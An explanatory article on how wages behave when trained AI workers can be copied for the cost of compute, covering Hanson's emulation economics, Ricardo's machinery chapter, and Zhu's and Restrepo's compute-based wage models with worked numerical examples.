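# Wages when trained workers can be copied for the cost of computing

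## What it means to copy a trained worker

An AI system that has learned a job is stored as a file, a long list of numbers that a developer adjusts during training until the system does the work well. Anyone who has the file can load it onto a second set of chips to get a second worker. Each running instance is a copy, and thousands of copies can work at the same time. The economics of copied labour is the study of how wages and other incomes change when the supply of workers can grow in this way.

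Raising and educating a contract lawyer takes about twenty-five years, from childhood through law school, and somebody has to pay for all of it again for the next one. Once a model has been trained to do the same work, a company can add another lawyer by loading the model onto more chips, and the copy starts the same afternoon with everything the original knew. *If Uploads Come First*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1994), makes this point about simulated human brains, arguing that copies need no upbringing or professional training, so their number can grow as fast as factories can build the hardware.

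For now, the idea of copying a whole worker is a simplification. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the research group tried six models on real tasks from its own work in November 2026, and none met its standard for an employee. But models do parts of many jobs, so a unit smaller than a worker is useful. A copy-hour is the amount of AI work that replaces one hour of a given person's output at equal quality. A copy that works twice as fast as that person delivers a copy-hour in thirty minutes.

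### Paying once and paying by the hour

Training cost is what the developer spends to produce the model, and the developer pays it once, however many copies later run. Running cost, which the industry calls inference cost, is the cost of the compute a copy uses while it works, and someone must pay it for every hour the copy runs. Compute is the capacity of chips and data centres to perform calculations, power included, and its rental rate is the price of using a unit of it, such as one chip for one hour. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and a copy needs thirty chips for five minutes to do an hour's worth of contract review, the copy uses two and a half chip-hours and the running cost is $5.

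Training a model costs far more than running a copy of it. Developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, according to Epoch AI, while each running copy needs a few dozen. A developer can spread the training cost over every hour that every copy works, so it can spend far more than anyone would to educate one lawyer. If training costs $1 billion and running a copy costs $5 an hour, the average cost is $1,005 an hour over the first million hours and $6 an hour over a billion. Whether another copy is worth running depends on the cost of the next hour, which is $5 in either case.

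Developers keep replacing their models, so for the company as a whole training looks like a permanent expense rather than a one-time one, and it is sometimes larger than the expense of running the models. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent about $4.1 billion on compute for training and research in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on running its models. Its revenue was $4.5 billion. That left about $1.8 billion after running costs, less than half of what it spent on training and research.

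### Why the supply of copies follows the supply of chips

Duplicating the file costs next to nothing, but a copy can work only by running on chips, and chips need factories, electricity, water and land. The supply of copies can therefore respond to demand only as readily as the supply of compute does. Zhu (2026) uses this point in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?* to reject the conclusion that AI labour is in unlimited supply at a price of zero and that wages must therefore fall towards zero.

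Economists call this responsiveness the elasticity of supply. If the rental rate of chips rises by 10 per cent and owners offer 50 per cent more chip-hours, supply is elastic. If lawyers' pay rises by 10 per cent and lawyers offer 2 per cent more hours, supply is inelastic. In the extreme case of perfectly elastic supply, sellers will provide any quantity at $2, so extra demand cannot push the price higher.

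The supply of compute looks very elastic over several years. Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity of AI chips has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022, much faster than any law school expands. Better hardware design adds to the supply. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had recently grown 4.6 times in a year, against 2.6 times for raw computing capacity. Over weeks or months, however, the supply is limited to the chips that already exist. In an analysis of a possible shortage, Epoch AI expects demand from agents to drive up the price of access to the best models if current trends continue. The way models improve could also limit the number of copies. As *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* describes, if better performance comes from letting a model compute for longer on each task, each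 copy needs more hardware and fewer can run at once.

### Marginal product and the other terms

In a competitive market, an employer pays for each unit of an input what one more unit would add, which economists call the input's marginal product. If ten reviewers clear 100 contracts a week and eleven clear 108, the eleventh has a marginal product of eight contracts. At $200 a contract, the firm will pay up to $1,600 a week for her. Her pay depends on those eight contracts, not on the average output of nearly ten per reviewer. A machine can raise average output while lowering what one more person adds, and Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) argue in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that automation widens the gap between the two.

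Copies can raise or lower that $1,600, depending on whether they complement the person's work or substitute for it. Copies that review contracts are a substitute for a human reviewer because they can take the reviewer's place. Once they can review the same eight contracts for $300, the eleventh reviewer is worth only $300 a week to the firm. The same copies are a complement to a partner who needs the reviews to close deals, because they make her more productive. If she closed 20 deals a week while she waited for reviews, she may close 40 when they arrive immediately, and her week is then worth about twice as much.

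Returns to scale describe how output changes when all inputs grow together. Under constant returns, doubling the reviewers, offices and chips takes the firm from 100 contracts to 200. If one input, such as land, stays fixed, doubling the others might raise output only to 150. Trained models have the opposite effect. In a worked example from Epoch AI, doubling both the compute for training and the compute for running copies quadruples output, because twice as many copies run and each is twice as efficient. Epoch expects the effect to stop after some number of doublings, and the example ignores the fall in prices that the extra output would probably cause.

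Economists define rent as the income an owner receives above what it takes to keep an asset in supply. If the owner of a chip would keep it in service for $1 an hour and the market pays $2, the extra dollar is rent. The labour share is the fraction of total income that goes to human workers. If an economy's income rises from $100 to $300 while its wage bill rises from $60 to $90, workers as a group earn 50 per cent more, but the labour share falls from 60 per cent to 30 per cent.

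### A floor for copies and a ceiling for people

Go back to the copy that reviews contracts at a running cost of $5 per copy-hour. Nobody will run it for a price of $4, because the chips and power cost more than the work brings in. So $5 is a floor under the price of a copy. An employer who can get the work for $5 will also refuse to pay a person $6 for the same thing. Where competition has brought the price of copies down to their running cost, $5 is therefore a ceiling on the wage of a person who does that work. (If the owner of the model can get away with charging $9, the ceiling is $9.)

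The $5 cost of running a copy sets a ceiling on the human wage, but the wage can still fall below it. If enough displaced reviewers compete for the remaining work, the wage can settle at $3, and employers will then hire people and leave the chips for other uses. The ceiling itself drops to $2.50 if better software halves the compute that a review needs.

Only other work that the person could do, or an income that lets her turn down a bad offer, might hold a human wage up. The subsistence wage, meaning the lowest pay that covers a worker's upkeep, is the $5 running cost for the copy, but a person who has to buy food and housing may need $8 for each hour worked. No market mechanism keeps the wage ceiling above that $8.

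### Four questions about income

Much of the disagreement about AI and wages seems to come from people answering different questions: what copies earn for their owners, what a worker earns after copies have displaced her, what the average person earns in wages, and what people receive from all sources, including property and public payments.

An invented town shows how far apart the answers can be. Ten of its 100 workers review contracts at $60 an hour and the other ninety do other work at $30, so the average wage is $33. Then copies become available that review contracts for $5 a copy-hour. The ten reviewers move to unfamiliar jobs at $25, while cheaper contract review raises the pay of the other ninety to $36. The average wage rises by about 6 per cent, to $34.90, even though the reviewers' pay has fallen by 58 per cent. Total income depends on who owns the chips. If the townspeople do,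 and their income from property rises from $10 to $20 per hour worked, their average total income rises from $43 to $54.90 per hour worked. If the owners live elsewhere, the town gets only the wages and whatever property income it had before.

The handloom weavers of early industrial Britain suffered something like the reviewers' fate. As factories began to adopt the power loom, the weavers' weekly pay fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, while factory workers' pay stayed near 120. Cotton was booming for much of this time, and its share of the British economy rose from 4–5 per cent in 1805–1807 to 7–8 per cent in 1811–1813. Acemoglu and Johnson, who assembled these figures from earlier historians, find that real wages across the economy stagnated until at least the 1820s, so the weavers had few better jobs to move to.

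*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) finds that in an economy where compute can do every job, average wages can end up higher than before while labour's share of income goes to zero. In Hanson's model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, wages may fall below human subsistence while income per person rises rapidly, provided that humans keep a constant fraction of the capital. This is a large proviso, because a fraction that humans hold on average does not help a person who owns nothing.

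### From Ricardo's machines to AI agents

David Ricardo, a founder of modern economics, had to separate two of these questions to correct his own mistake. As late as 1819, he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. He had reasoned that if a machine displaced stocking-makers, the owner of the capital that had employed them would invest it in another trade, and the workers would have the same wages and cheaper goods to spend them on. He withdrew this claim in 1821, in a new chapter called "On Machinery" in the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He wrote that he had wrongly supposed that whenever the income of landlords and capitalists rose, the fund that supports labourers would rise too.

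His example is a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays a year's wages. The workers produce goods worth £15,000, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000. Then one year he has half the men build a machine, which is worth £7,500. The other half produce goods worth £7,500, so his profit is still £2,000. The capitalist is exactly as rich as before, but after he takes that profit out of the goods, only £5,500 remains for the next year's wages, less than half the original £13,000.

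Ricardo's case depends on total output falling, and critics attacked that premise. Nassau Senior replied in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830) that the output of cotton cloth for home use had risen from 227 million yards a year in 1816–1820 to 400 million in 1824–1828, while the power loom was in use. Freni and Salvadori's *Ricardo on Machinery* (2016), however, identifies two sets of assumptions under which Ricardo's example works. Ricardo himself qualified his argument. He thought inventions arrive gradually, capitalists would save part of their gains and hire again, and a country that discouraged machinery would only drive its capital abroad.

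A second case in the same chapter, which Senior treated separately, bears more directly on copies. A farmer who employs 100 men finds that he would get a larger crop if he used the food of fifty of them to feed horses instead. Output can rise while the demand for labour falls, so figures on cloth production are not evidence against this case. Like a copy, the horse is a worker with its own upkeep, and the farmer chooses between feeding the horse and feeding the man.

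It is uncertain why Ricardo changed his mind. He had rejected a similar argument from the economist John Barton in 1817, so Acemoglu and Johnson suspect that the distress of the weavers did more to persuade him. In a letter of June 1821, he wrote that if machinery could do all the work that labour does, "there would be no demand for labor".

Horses take years to breed and raise. Hanson's 1994 essay removed that delay by imagining a contract lawyer whose brain has been scanned into software, and who agrees to let someone else pay to copy her. Work since 2025 starts instead from AI systems that turn compute into labour. Restrepo's and Zhu's models are set up differently, but in both the cost of compute caps wages.

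## How competition among copies sets their price

Hanson's 1994 essay works out the price of a copy using the example of a scanned contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she is neutral about whether the world should hold more people like her. The original will keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, while the copy will start with only her skills. Hanson reasons that the lawyer might agree if she expected the copy to find life worth living, which depends on whether a contract lawyer's wages cover some minimum standard of living.

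Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people practise contract law at $60 an hour. The hardware to run a copy rents for $3 an hour, and the lawyer would want a copy to have another $2 for comforts, so a copy needs $5 an hour and earns $60. An investor can pay to set up a copy, take most of the $55 difference in repayments, and still leave the copy with a deal it thinks worthwhile. Other investors then finance more copies. If pay halves each time the number of lawyers doubles, it falls to $30 with 2,000 lawyers, and a copy still earns $25 more than it needs. With 12,000 lawyers, pay is $5, which leaves nothing to repay investors, so they stop financing copies. The trade now employs twelve times as many lawyers, but few of the original thousand are among them, because they can earn more in other jobs.

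Most people would probably turn the investor down, and Hanson grants that most scanned lawyers might too, but their refusals would have little effect on pay. A human lawyer who is happy to work for $5 an hour can offer perhaps 2,000 hours a year, far too few to lower the market wage, whereas copies of one scanned lawyer who is happy with $5 can fill all 12,000 places. If ninety-nine other scanned lawyers insist on $40, they lose their clients to those copies once pay drops below $40. So pay ends up near the lowest wage that any one capable original will accept, and a large share of contract lawyers may be copies of the same person.

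Hanson counts wages per unit of work done, so the winning worker need not be the one who asks for the least per hour. A lawyer who asks for $10 an hour and reviews two contracts in that time costs $5 a contract, so she beats a colleague who asks for $6 and reviews one. Hanson thinks a single family of copies would do less well in creative trades, because its members think alike, but that contract law might favour a large number of standardised workers with a shared reputation. Copies can also enter a trade that no scanned person has learned, because somebody can lend a copy the money to train as long as pay in that trade covers the cost of learning it.

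### Paying for the training

Pay that covers only the upkeep of a copy leaves nothing for whoever trained the original. In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson gave a fuller rule. The wage for a type of job must fall to the cost of renting and running the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra payoff gets two productive emulations to compete for the work. (An emulation, or "em" in his later writing, is a scanned brain running as software.) Per hour of work, the rule is:

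price = hardware + training cost ÷ (copies × hours per copy) + return needed to attract a second supplier

Suppose hardware costs $3 an hour, training costs $50 million and each copy works 5,000 hours in its lifetime. If the trade uses 10,000 copies, the training cost is spread over 50 million hours and adds $1 an hour to the hardware cost. If it uses a million copies, the training cost is spread over 5 billion hours and adds one cent an hour.

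Hanson does not estimate the return that attracts a second supplier. One way to estimate it is to assume that the second supplier must also spend $50 million on training and will win half of the work. Each supplier must then recover the same cost over half as many hours.

| Copies in the trade | Hardware per hour | Price that covers one supplier's costs | Price that covers two suppliers' costs |
|---|---|---|---|
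| 10,000 | $3.00 | $4.00 | $5.00 |
| 1,000,000 | $3.00 | $3.01 | $3.02 |

A lone supplier can charge $4.99 in the small trade without attracting competitors, but barely more than its costs in the large one. Competition should therefore push prices closest to the cost of hardware in work that employs many copies, such as routine office work, and leave larger margins in narrow specialities.

The actual price may be higher than this estimate. Once both suppliers have spent their $50 million, each can gain customers by undercutting the other, and the price may fall to $3, where neither recovers any of that money. A newcomer that expects such a price war will stay out even if the price is $6 or $7. The rule gives a price near cost only if the newcomer has some reason to expect a better outcome, such as a product that differs a little from the incumbent's.

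A supplier can also earn more by being better than the rest. *Boost For Being Best*, a post with draft text for the paperback of Hanson's book on emulations, estimates how much. If investors choose from 10 billion people, and productivity varies as widely as wages do today, the best person at a task is four to five times as productive as the median person but only about 3 per cent better than the runner-up. An employer will therefore pay at most 3 per cent more for her. On a price of $3.01 that is nine cents an hour, or $450 million over 5 billion hours, which is nine times the cost of the training. If the two best families of copies agree not to compete with each other, they have to beat only the third best, which is about 5 per cent behind the leader.

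Hanson's own forecast is less exact than the rule. In *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016), he expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs. If those costs were $3, wages could be as high as about $12.

The rule shrinks differences in pay, according to a passage from the book that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted on Econlib, an economics website. Talented people earn a premium today because they are rare. Investors can make as many copies of the most able emulation as of any other, so most of that premium disappears and only differences in training cost remain. If a copied lawyer and a copied janitor need the same hardware, they cost about the same, and employers will want more lawyers and fewer janitors than they hire now.

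### Owned copies and free copies

So far the lawyer and her copies have been free people who choose their work. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson lists other possibilities. Copies might be illegal workers, an owner's property, free but at risk of eviction from their hardware, or free but in debt. He argues that his conclusions about wages hardly depend on which of these is most common. Whatever the copies' status, a client pays for a lawyer's work, and the price depends on how many copies offer it.

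While a copy earns more than its upkeep, who gets the surplus depends on who owns the copy and whether it is in debt. At $60 an hour, a free copy with no debts keeps the $55 left after upkeep. An indebted copy pays most of that to a lender, and an owned copy's owner takes all of it. Caplan describes the same division in his lecture notes on human slavery, *Why Do Slaves Cost Money?*. Where slaves and free labourers did the same work, an owner could rent out a slave for about a free labourer's daily wage and keep what was left after the slave's upkeep, which is why slaves had a price. As a copy's wage falls towards its upkeep, this surplus shrinks, and owning the copy becomes worth little more than owning the chips it runs on. Hanson told io9 that slavery offers little profit when wages are near subsistence.

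The two cases do not match exactly, because a free lawyer who insists on her $2 of comforts costs $5 an hour, while an owner who refuses to provide them can sell the same work for $3. Hanson argues that selection closes this gap. Investors lend to the originals who accept the least for what they produce, and those originals make more copies. After many rounds, the only comforts left are those that make the copy productive enough to cover their cost, which owners would also want to provide. In *The Future of Slavery*, he adds that a shortage of slaves would not limit slavery, since copies of one enslaved emulation could fill every slave's job. He still expects slavery to be rare, because most jobs are complex and coercion works poorly for complex work.

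### How far the premises hold for AI models

Caplan used an exam question for his doctoral students, which he answered on Econlib (2013), to show how much wages depend on free entry. In the question, researchers patent an AI system that can replace any worker and costs nothing to run. While the patent lasts, its holder limits the supply and charges more than the running cost, so human wages fall but not to zero. When the patent expires, anyone can run the same system, and wages fall to zero.

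*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) documents fast growth in the number of AI models, of firms that create them and of firms that host them. Much of this growth comes from open models, whose files anyone can download. A firm that hosts a downloaded model has no training cost to recover, so it can afford to sell access at the cost of the hardware. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that each major open release led rival developers to cut the prices of their closed models, whose files they keep private. It also finds that market concentration fell from 4,558 to 2,086 on an index that sums the squares of firms' percentage market shares. On this index, a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market split equally among five firms scores 2,000.

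Demirer and colleagues nevertheless find that open models cost about 90 per cent less than closed models of the same measured intelligence. Open models' share of the text that customers process stays below 30 per cent, even though closed models should have almost no customers if buyers saw the two as equal. In *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, whoisnnamdi takes this to mean that buyers care about much more than intelligence. Some buyers may also be slow to switch, which would make the premium temporary.

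In *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on competing hosts in three rounds and found that copies of the same model varied sharply in quality, speed and availability. One host's version answered knowledge questions almost normally but failed badly at multi-step reasoning. Hosts with higher prices were consistently faster, but their work was not reliably better. A firm that needs sound contract reviews therefore has to test its supplier or pay extra for one it trusts, and either way the work costs more than the lowest listed price.

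Whether hardware for a copy stays at $3 an hour as demand grows depends partly on how much time builders have to expand the infrastructure. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) models the supply of compute as X = κp^η, where p is its price, κ is the scale of the infrastructure and η is the elasticity of supply. With infrastructure fixed, the price rises as people use more compute. If demand quadruples and η is 2, the price doubles, and hardware for a copy rises from $3 to $6 an hour. If η is 10, it rises only to $3.45. If builders also quadruple the infrastructure, the price returns to $3.

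Caplan doubts that builders could keep up. In a critical review of *The Age of Em* on Econlib, he argued that zoning, natural resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks would slow an economy of emulations, and that he would be amazed if it even doubled the world's growth rate. Hanson, who had assumed an economy that doubles every month, replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that someone could have used the same argument to rule out the jumps in growth that came with farming and industry, which obstacles delayed but did not prevent. Wages can fall a long way without monthly doubling. If Caplan is right about the bottlenecks, hardware stays above $3 for longer, and the owners of existing chips collect the difference.

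### Caplan and the human owners

Caplan's main complaint about the phrase "subsistence wages" was that it describes the machines. On Econlib in 2011, after a conversation with Hanson, he summed up their shared view as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". The economist Julian Simon argued that population growth makes people richer, while Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that it keeps wages near subsistence. On this view, human wages fall along with the machines' wages, but humans can consume far more than before because they own the land, the capital and the machines.

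Five years later Caplan objected to Hanson calling humans in the age of emulations "marginalized". He wrote on Econlib that if foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90 per cent of the industrial world's assets, nobody would call them marginalized, however few of them ran companies. Hanson replied that he had borrowed the word from audiences who disliked the thought of humans leaving the centre of the action, even when they understood that humans could own most of the new economy for a while.

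The two economists hardly disagree about wages here. Hanson already argued in his 1994 essay that most people could stop working and still get richer if they held shares in the firms that lend to copies, and if enough of the copies' wages went to repaying those loans. Investors can earn money even at a price that barely covers costs, because the $3 for hardware includes an ordinary return to whoever paid for it. If that return is 50 cents an hour, a million copies that each work 5,000 hours bring their investors $2.5 billion in total.

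Caplan and Hanson both say that people who own nothing get none of it. In Caplan's exam answer, they starve after the patent expires unless charity or redistribution through taxes supports them. Hanson told io9 that humans without assets "may or may not get charity from other humans".

Caplan also questioned whether the owners could keep their property. Emulations that run much faster than people would live through many generations in one calendar year. He calculated that if each generation had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human wealth, the chance over a year would be around 40 per cent, which implies about a hundred generations. Hanson answered that he had offered a secure human retirement only as "a reasonable hope". He expects the whole era to last a year or two and says little about what comes after.

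### Laws and agreements that might hold wages up

A government could set a minimum wage for copies or limit how many anyone may run. Hanson accepted in the io9 interview that a minimum wage could raise pay, but he expected business to move to places without one and employers to evade it with hidden copies. Enforcement would have to be harsher the further the legal wage stood above the market wage. In IEEE Spectrum, he similarly predicts that bans would lead to a sprawling black market unless enforcement is global and draconian. In 1994, Hanson preferred to accept copies. If voters forced politicians to act, he thought it would be better to tax copies and give the proceeds to the people who would otherwise lose out than to ban copies. He acknowledged that, counted per copy, this tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

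The point about hidden copies seems the weaker half of this reply. At $2 per chip-hour, the $3 an hour of hardware for each lawyer is one and a half chips, so the 12,000 lawyers in the earlier example need 18,000 chips, plus power and cooling. One law firm might hide a few copies, but an inspector could find a supply large enough to set the wage for the trade. Competition from abroad is harder to answer. An employer can send a contract to a data centre in another country and back in seconds, so a national minimum wage does not protect the local reviewer unless the law also stops her employer from buying the review there.

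Copies might instead agree among themselves not to work for less. Hanson says in a footnote that his argument needs enough willing originals that they cannot effectively conspire to keep wages high. He also expects some families to control how many copies they make, much as a software company sets its prices. In *Boost For Being Best*, he says that families that cannot hold their members to a set wage will die out because they never recover the cost of training.

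But an agreement within one family does not stop another family from undercutting it. If every family charges $40 an hour and a copy costs $5 an hour to run, the first family to charge slightly less makes nearly $35 an hour on each copy it adds, and it can add thousands. To prevent this, the agreement would have to include every capable original and everyone investors might scan next.

### From scanned brains to trained models

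Caplan came to think that the whole analysis depended on which people investors chose to scan. He expected them to pick the most docile people and treat the copies as slaves, which he thought would make at least 90 per cent of the details in Hanson's book wrong. In *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson replied that he could not see how temperament would change the main economic results, including that a fast-growing population of copies pushes wages down. Hanson has the stronger argument about wages. They fall because suppliers can add workers cheaply and compete for the same jobs, whether those workers are trained models or scanned people.

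Much of the 1994 story concerns what the lawyer wants, which does not carry over to AI models. She has to consent to each copy, whereas the owner of a model's file decides how many copies to run, and today's owners do not ask the model. The copies do not have to be paid $2 for comforts, so the price can fall directly to the cost of hardware and training, without generations of selection for people who will accept less. AI models also add no cost for rest. By contrast, Hanson told io9 that an emulation that works eight hours and then rests for sixteen uses three times as much hardware per working hour as one that works eight hours and ends. If hardware costs $3 an hour, the emulation that rests has to earn $9 for each hour it works.

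Dourado, who accepts Hanson's wage economics, thinks employers would have another reason to prefer software without feelings. Human-like copies would bring back the cost of managing people, and they would have moral claims on their employers. In *The behavioral economics of strong AI*, he recalls predictions that people would one day phone a robot travel agent. They got booking websites instead, which can be used without small talk and monitored without causing offence.

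Because the owners set the price of copies, competition depends on how many owners have a good enough model. Hanson assumes 1,000 competing originals when he forecasts wages within a factor of four of hardware cost. The market for AI models is closer to one with five equal firms, which makes tacit agreement on prices easier and gives each firm more room to charge above cost. Open models reduce that room because anyone with chips can run one.

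Emulations would also be much closer substitutes for people than AI models are. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson said that emulations are so similar to humans that if they are much better at any job, they are probably better at almost all of them. When machines are very different from people, each is more likely to keep many jobs that it does better. A model that reviews contracts for $3.01 an hour may be unable to calm a client whose deal has just collapsed, so a lawyer who can do that does not have to match the model's price for that work.

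## The ceiling that copies put on human wages

An employer who can buy an hour of contract review from a copy for $5 will not pay a person more than $5 for the same work.

Zhu writes the comparison as a formula:

wage ≤ λ × k × r

Here λ is the number of agent-hours that replace one hour of the person's work, where an agent-hour is one copy running for one hour. A copy uses k chip-hours per agent-hour, and a chip rents for r per hour. The contract reviewer that ran on thirty chips for five minutes has λ = 1/12, k = 30 and r = $2, which again gives $5.

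While firms use both people and copies for the same work, the wage equals the ceiling, because at any other wage they would use only the cheaper of the two. The number of people in the trade then doesn't affect the wage. If a thousand more people qualify as reviewers, firms switch off some copies and the wage stays at $5, though it can drop below $5 if so many qualify that no copies are left. But if chips become twice as expensive, the ceiling doubles to $10. Zhu concludes that the market for compute now sets the price of this work, and that policies aimed at compute can therefore change wages. A 20 per cent tax on chip rental raises the ceiling from $5 to $6 if sellers pass all of it on. Cheaper electricity for data centres lowers the ceiling.

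Zhu illustrates the formula with prices from 2024 and 2025, when an Nvidia H100, then a standard AI chip, rented for about $2 to $5 an hour. The table assumes that a leading model needs one hour of chip time to do an hour of senior professional work, and that a small model on an easier task needs three minutes.

| Agent-hours that replace one human hour (λ) | Small model, chip at $2 | Leading model, chip at $2 | Leading model, chip at $5 |
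|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0.05 | $1.00 | $2.50 |
| 1 | $0.10 | $2.00 | $5.00 |
| 2 | $0.20 | $4.00 | $10.00 |

The table uses real chip prices, but the rest is closer to a guess. To choose values of λ, Zhu cites studies in which AI cut the time a task took by 14 to 40 per cent. Those studies measured people working with an AI assistant, so they are weak evidence of how many agent-hours it takes to replace the person. The table is still useful for showing how widely the ceiling varies. The highest is 200 times the lowest, so a single figure for "the cost of AI labour" would be close to meaningless.

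The ceiling also falls as software improves. If k halves every year and chips stay at $2, a $5 ceiling falls to about 16 cents in five years. Zhu expects it to keep falling towards zero unless limits on hardware or model quality stop it.

### When a copy can replace only part of the work

The formula assumes that an employer can swap people for copies at a fixed rate, however many of each it already has, but the rate often varies. In a law firm, for example, the first few copies may take over reviewing routine clauses, while the last human reviewer handles the cases that confuse the copies.

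Economists describe this with an elasticity of substitution, σ. If human hours become 1 per cent more expensive relative to agent-hours, employers use σ per cent fewer human hours for each agent-hour. With H human hours, C agent-hours and a cost of c = k × r for each agent-hour, a firm that minimises its costs will pay

wage = c × m × (C ÷ H)^(1/σ)

where m reflects how useful a human hour is compared with an agent-hour. When σ is very large, the last term is close to 1 and the fixed ceiling returns, with m in the place of λ. For any smaller σ there is no fixed ceiling, because a person becomes more valuable as the number of copies per person grows.

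Suppose that σ is 2, m is 1 and an agent-hour costs $5. A firm that uses 16 agent-hours per human hour pays its people four times the cost of an agent-hour, or $20 an hour. Then the cost of an agent-hour falls to 50 cents. If the firm expands until it uses 1,600 agent-hours per human hour, it pays 40 times 50 cents, which is still $20. If it reaches only 400, it pays 20 times 50 cents, or $10.

So the wage depends on how much more work customers buy when it gets cheaper. To see how much, let w, c′ and p be the percentage changes in the wage, the cost of an agent-hour and the price of a finished review. People account for a share s of the cost of a review, customers buy ε per cent more reviews when the price falls by 1 per cent, and people offer η per cent more hours when the wage rises by 1 per cent. Then, for small changes:

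p = s × w + (1 − s) × c′

η × w = −σ × (w − p) − ε × p

The second line sets the change in hours that people offer equal to the change in hours that firms want. Solving the two together gives

w = c′ × (σ − ε)(1 − s) ÷ [η + σ(1 − s) + εs]

The wage falls with the cost of copies if σ is greater than ε, meaning that firms replace people with copies more readily than customers buy extra reviews. The wage holds steady if the two are equal and rises if σ is smaller. Suppose wages make up half the cost of a review and people work fixed hours. If σ is 4 and ε is 1, a 10 per cent fall in the cost of copies cuts the wage by about 6 per cent. If σ is 0.5 and ε is 1.5, the same fall raises the wage by about 5 per cent.

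If people will supply any number of hours at the going wage, η is infinite and the wage does not change when the cost of copies falls. Reviewers who can always earn $30 elsewhere leave when the firm offers $27, so the firm ends up with fewer reviewers and still pays them $30. Zhu wrongly claims that the wage in this case falls one for one with the cost of copies. That happens in the opposite case, when people cannot change their hours and customers buy a fixed amount of work.

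Most jobs mix work that copies can do with work they can't. Zhu contrasts a junior paralegal, who spends perhaps 80 per cent of her time on work that copies can do, with a senior litigator, who spends 30 per cent. Zhu expects their pay to diverge even if their formal qualifications are similar. But the paralegal's remaining 20 per cent may not protect her much. If five paralegals each spend a day a week deciding which contracts to send to a partner, one of them can make all those decisions once copies do the rest of their work. Copies put no ceiling on her pay for those decisions, but she has to compete with the other four for the job. All five stay busy only if the firm takes on five times as many contracts.

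### An economy where compute can do every task

Restrepo avoids guessing at σ for whole jobs by dividing the economy into tasks. In each task, people and compute simply add up:

work done = human hours + compute ÷ α

The number α is the compute needed to replicate one hour of human work in that task, so it is Zhu's λ × k measured separately for each task. Total output depends on the amount of each kind of work, and doubling every amount doubles output.

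Restrepo assumes that compute keeps growing without limit and that α eventually settles at a finite number for every task. The second assumption is his definition of artificial general intelligence, or AGI. It covers physical work, because computers can control machines. A finite α can still be enormous, so compute could do any job, but it might not be worth the expense. Unlike Zhu's k, α does not keep shrinking towards zero.

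Restrepo then separates two kinds of work. A task is a bottleneck if output cannot grow forever unless the amount of that work or the value of one more unit of it also grows forever. He suggests producing energy and maintaining infrastructure as examples. A task is supplementary if the economy can keep growing while people do the same amount of it and its value stays within bounds. Here he suggests hospitality, judicial work and perhaps academic economics.

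His first result is that compute eventually does at least some of the work in every bottleneck. Output grows without limit in this economy, because people could always spread the extra compute evenly over all tasks. A bottleneck task must therefore, by definition, either grow too or become ever more valuable. If the task grows, compute must be doing some of the work, because a fixed population cannot supply endless growth. If the task becomes more valuable instead, an extra hour of the work is eventually worth more than the α units of compute that could replace it, and somebody will use compute for it.

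### Why production turns into a sum

A small invented economy shows what the switch does to wages. It has two tasks, generating power and making repairs, and its output is √(power × repairs). Each unit of compute produces one unit of power, and 100 people each supply one hour of repairs. With 400 units of compute, output is 200. One more hour of repairs would add about 1 unit of output, so the wage is 1. With 40,000 units of compute, output is 2,000 and the wage is 10. More compute makes people better off here because only people can do repairs.

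Now engineers work out how to do an hour of repairs with 4 units of compute. With 40,000 units, the economy moves almost half of its compute into repairs and output jumps from 2,000 to 10,100. The wage falls from 10 to 1. An extra hour from a person now saves 4 units of compute, and each unit of compute adds only a quarter of a unit of output. Before the invention, output came from multiplying power by repairs. Afterwards it is a sum:

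output = ¼ × (compute + 4 × human hours)

Restrepo proves that the same thing happens with any production function that has constant returns to scale. The proof is short if all work is a bottleneck. Let F be the production function and Q the economy's total compute. For each task ω, let L(ω) be the human hours and Q(ω) the compute used. Output is the most that F can yield when the amount of work done on each task is L(ω) + Q(ω) ÷ α(ω).

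The trick is to count people in units of compute. Define the total resources in a task as

R(ω) = Q(ω) + α(ω) × L(ω)

The work done in the task is then just R(ω) ÷ α(ω). Added up over all tasks, the resources come to Q + Σ α(ω)L(ω), where Σ means the sum over tasks. The economy's problem is now to divide one pool among the tasks. Because of constant returns, a pool twice as large is best divided in the same proportions and yields twice the output. So output is a constant, A, times the size of the pool:

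Y = A × [Q + Σ α(ω)L(ω)]

A is the output that one more unit of compute adds, and in a competitive market it is also the price of compute. The pooling works only if compute is already used in every task, because nobody can turn a spare hour of repair work back into compute and use it to make power. The invented economy needs more than 400 units of compute to meet this condition. In general, Restrepo's first result guarantees that compute will come to be used in every task.

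People do the work that pays them most. Suppose replacing an hour of a nurse's scheduling would take 2 units of compute, and replacing an hour of her bedside care would take 10. If a unit of compute adds $3 of output, she can earn $6 an hour from scheduling or $30 from care, so she chooses care. Restrepo calls the larger number, 10, the compute-equivalent units of her skill. If she is the only worker and the economy has 990 units of compute, output is $3 × (990 + 10) = $3,000 and she earns 1 per cent of it. When compute has grown to 999,990 units, output is $3 million and she still earns $30.

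Once trained workers can be copied, a worker's pay depends on how much compute her task takes rather than on how many other people can do it. The compute a task takes may have little to do with how hard people find it, so an hour of clearing tables in a crowded restaurant could pay more than an hour of tax law.

### Work that people keep, and labour's share of income

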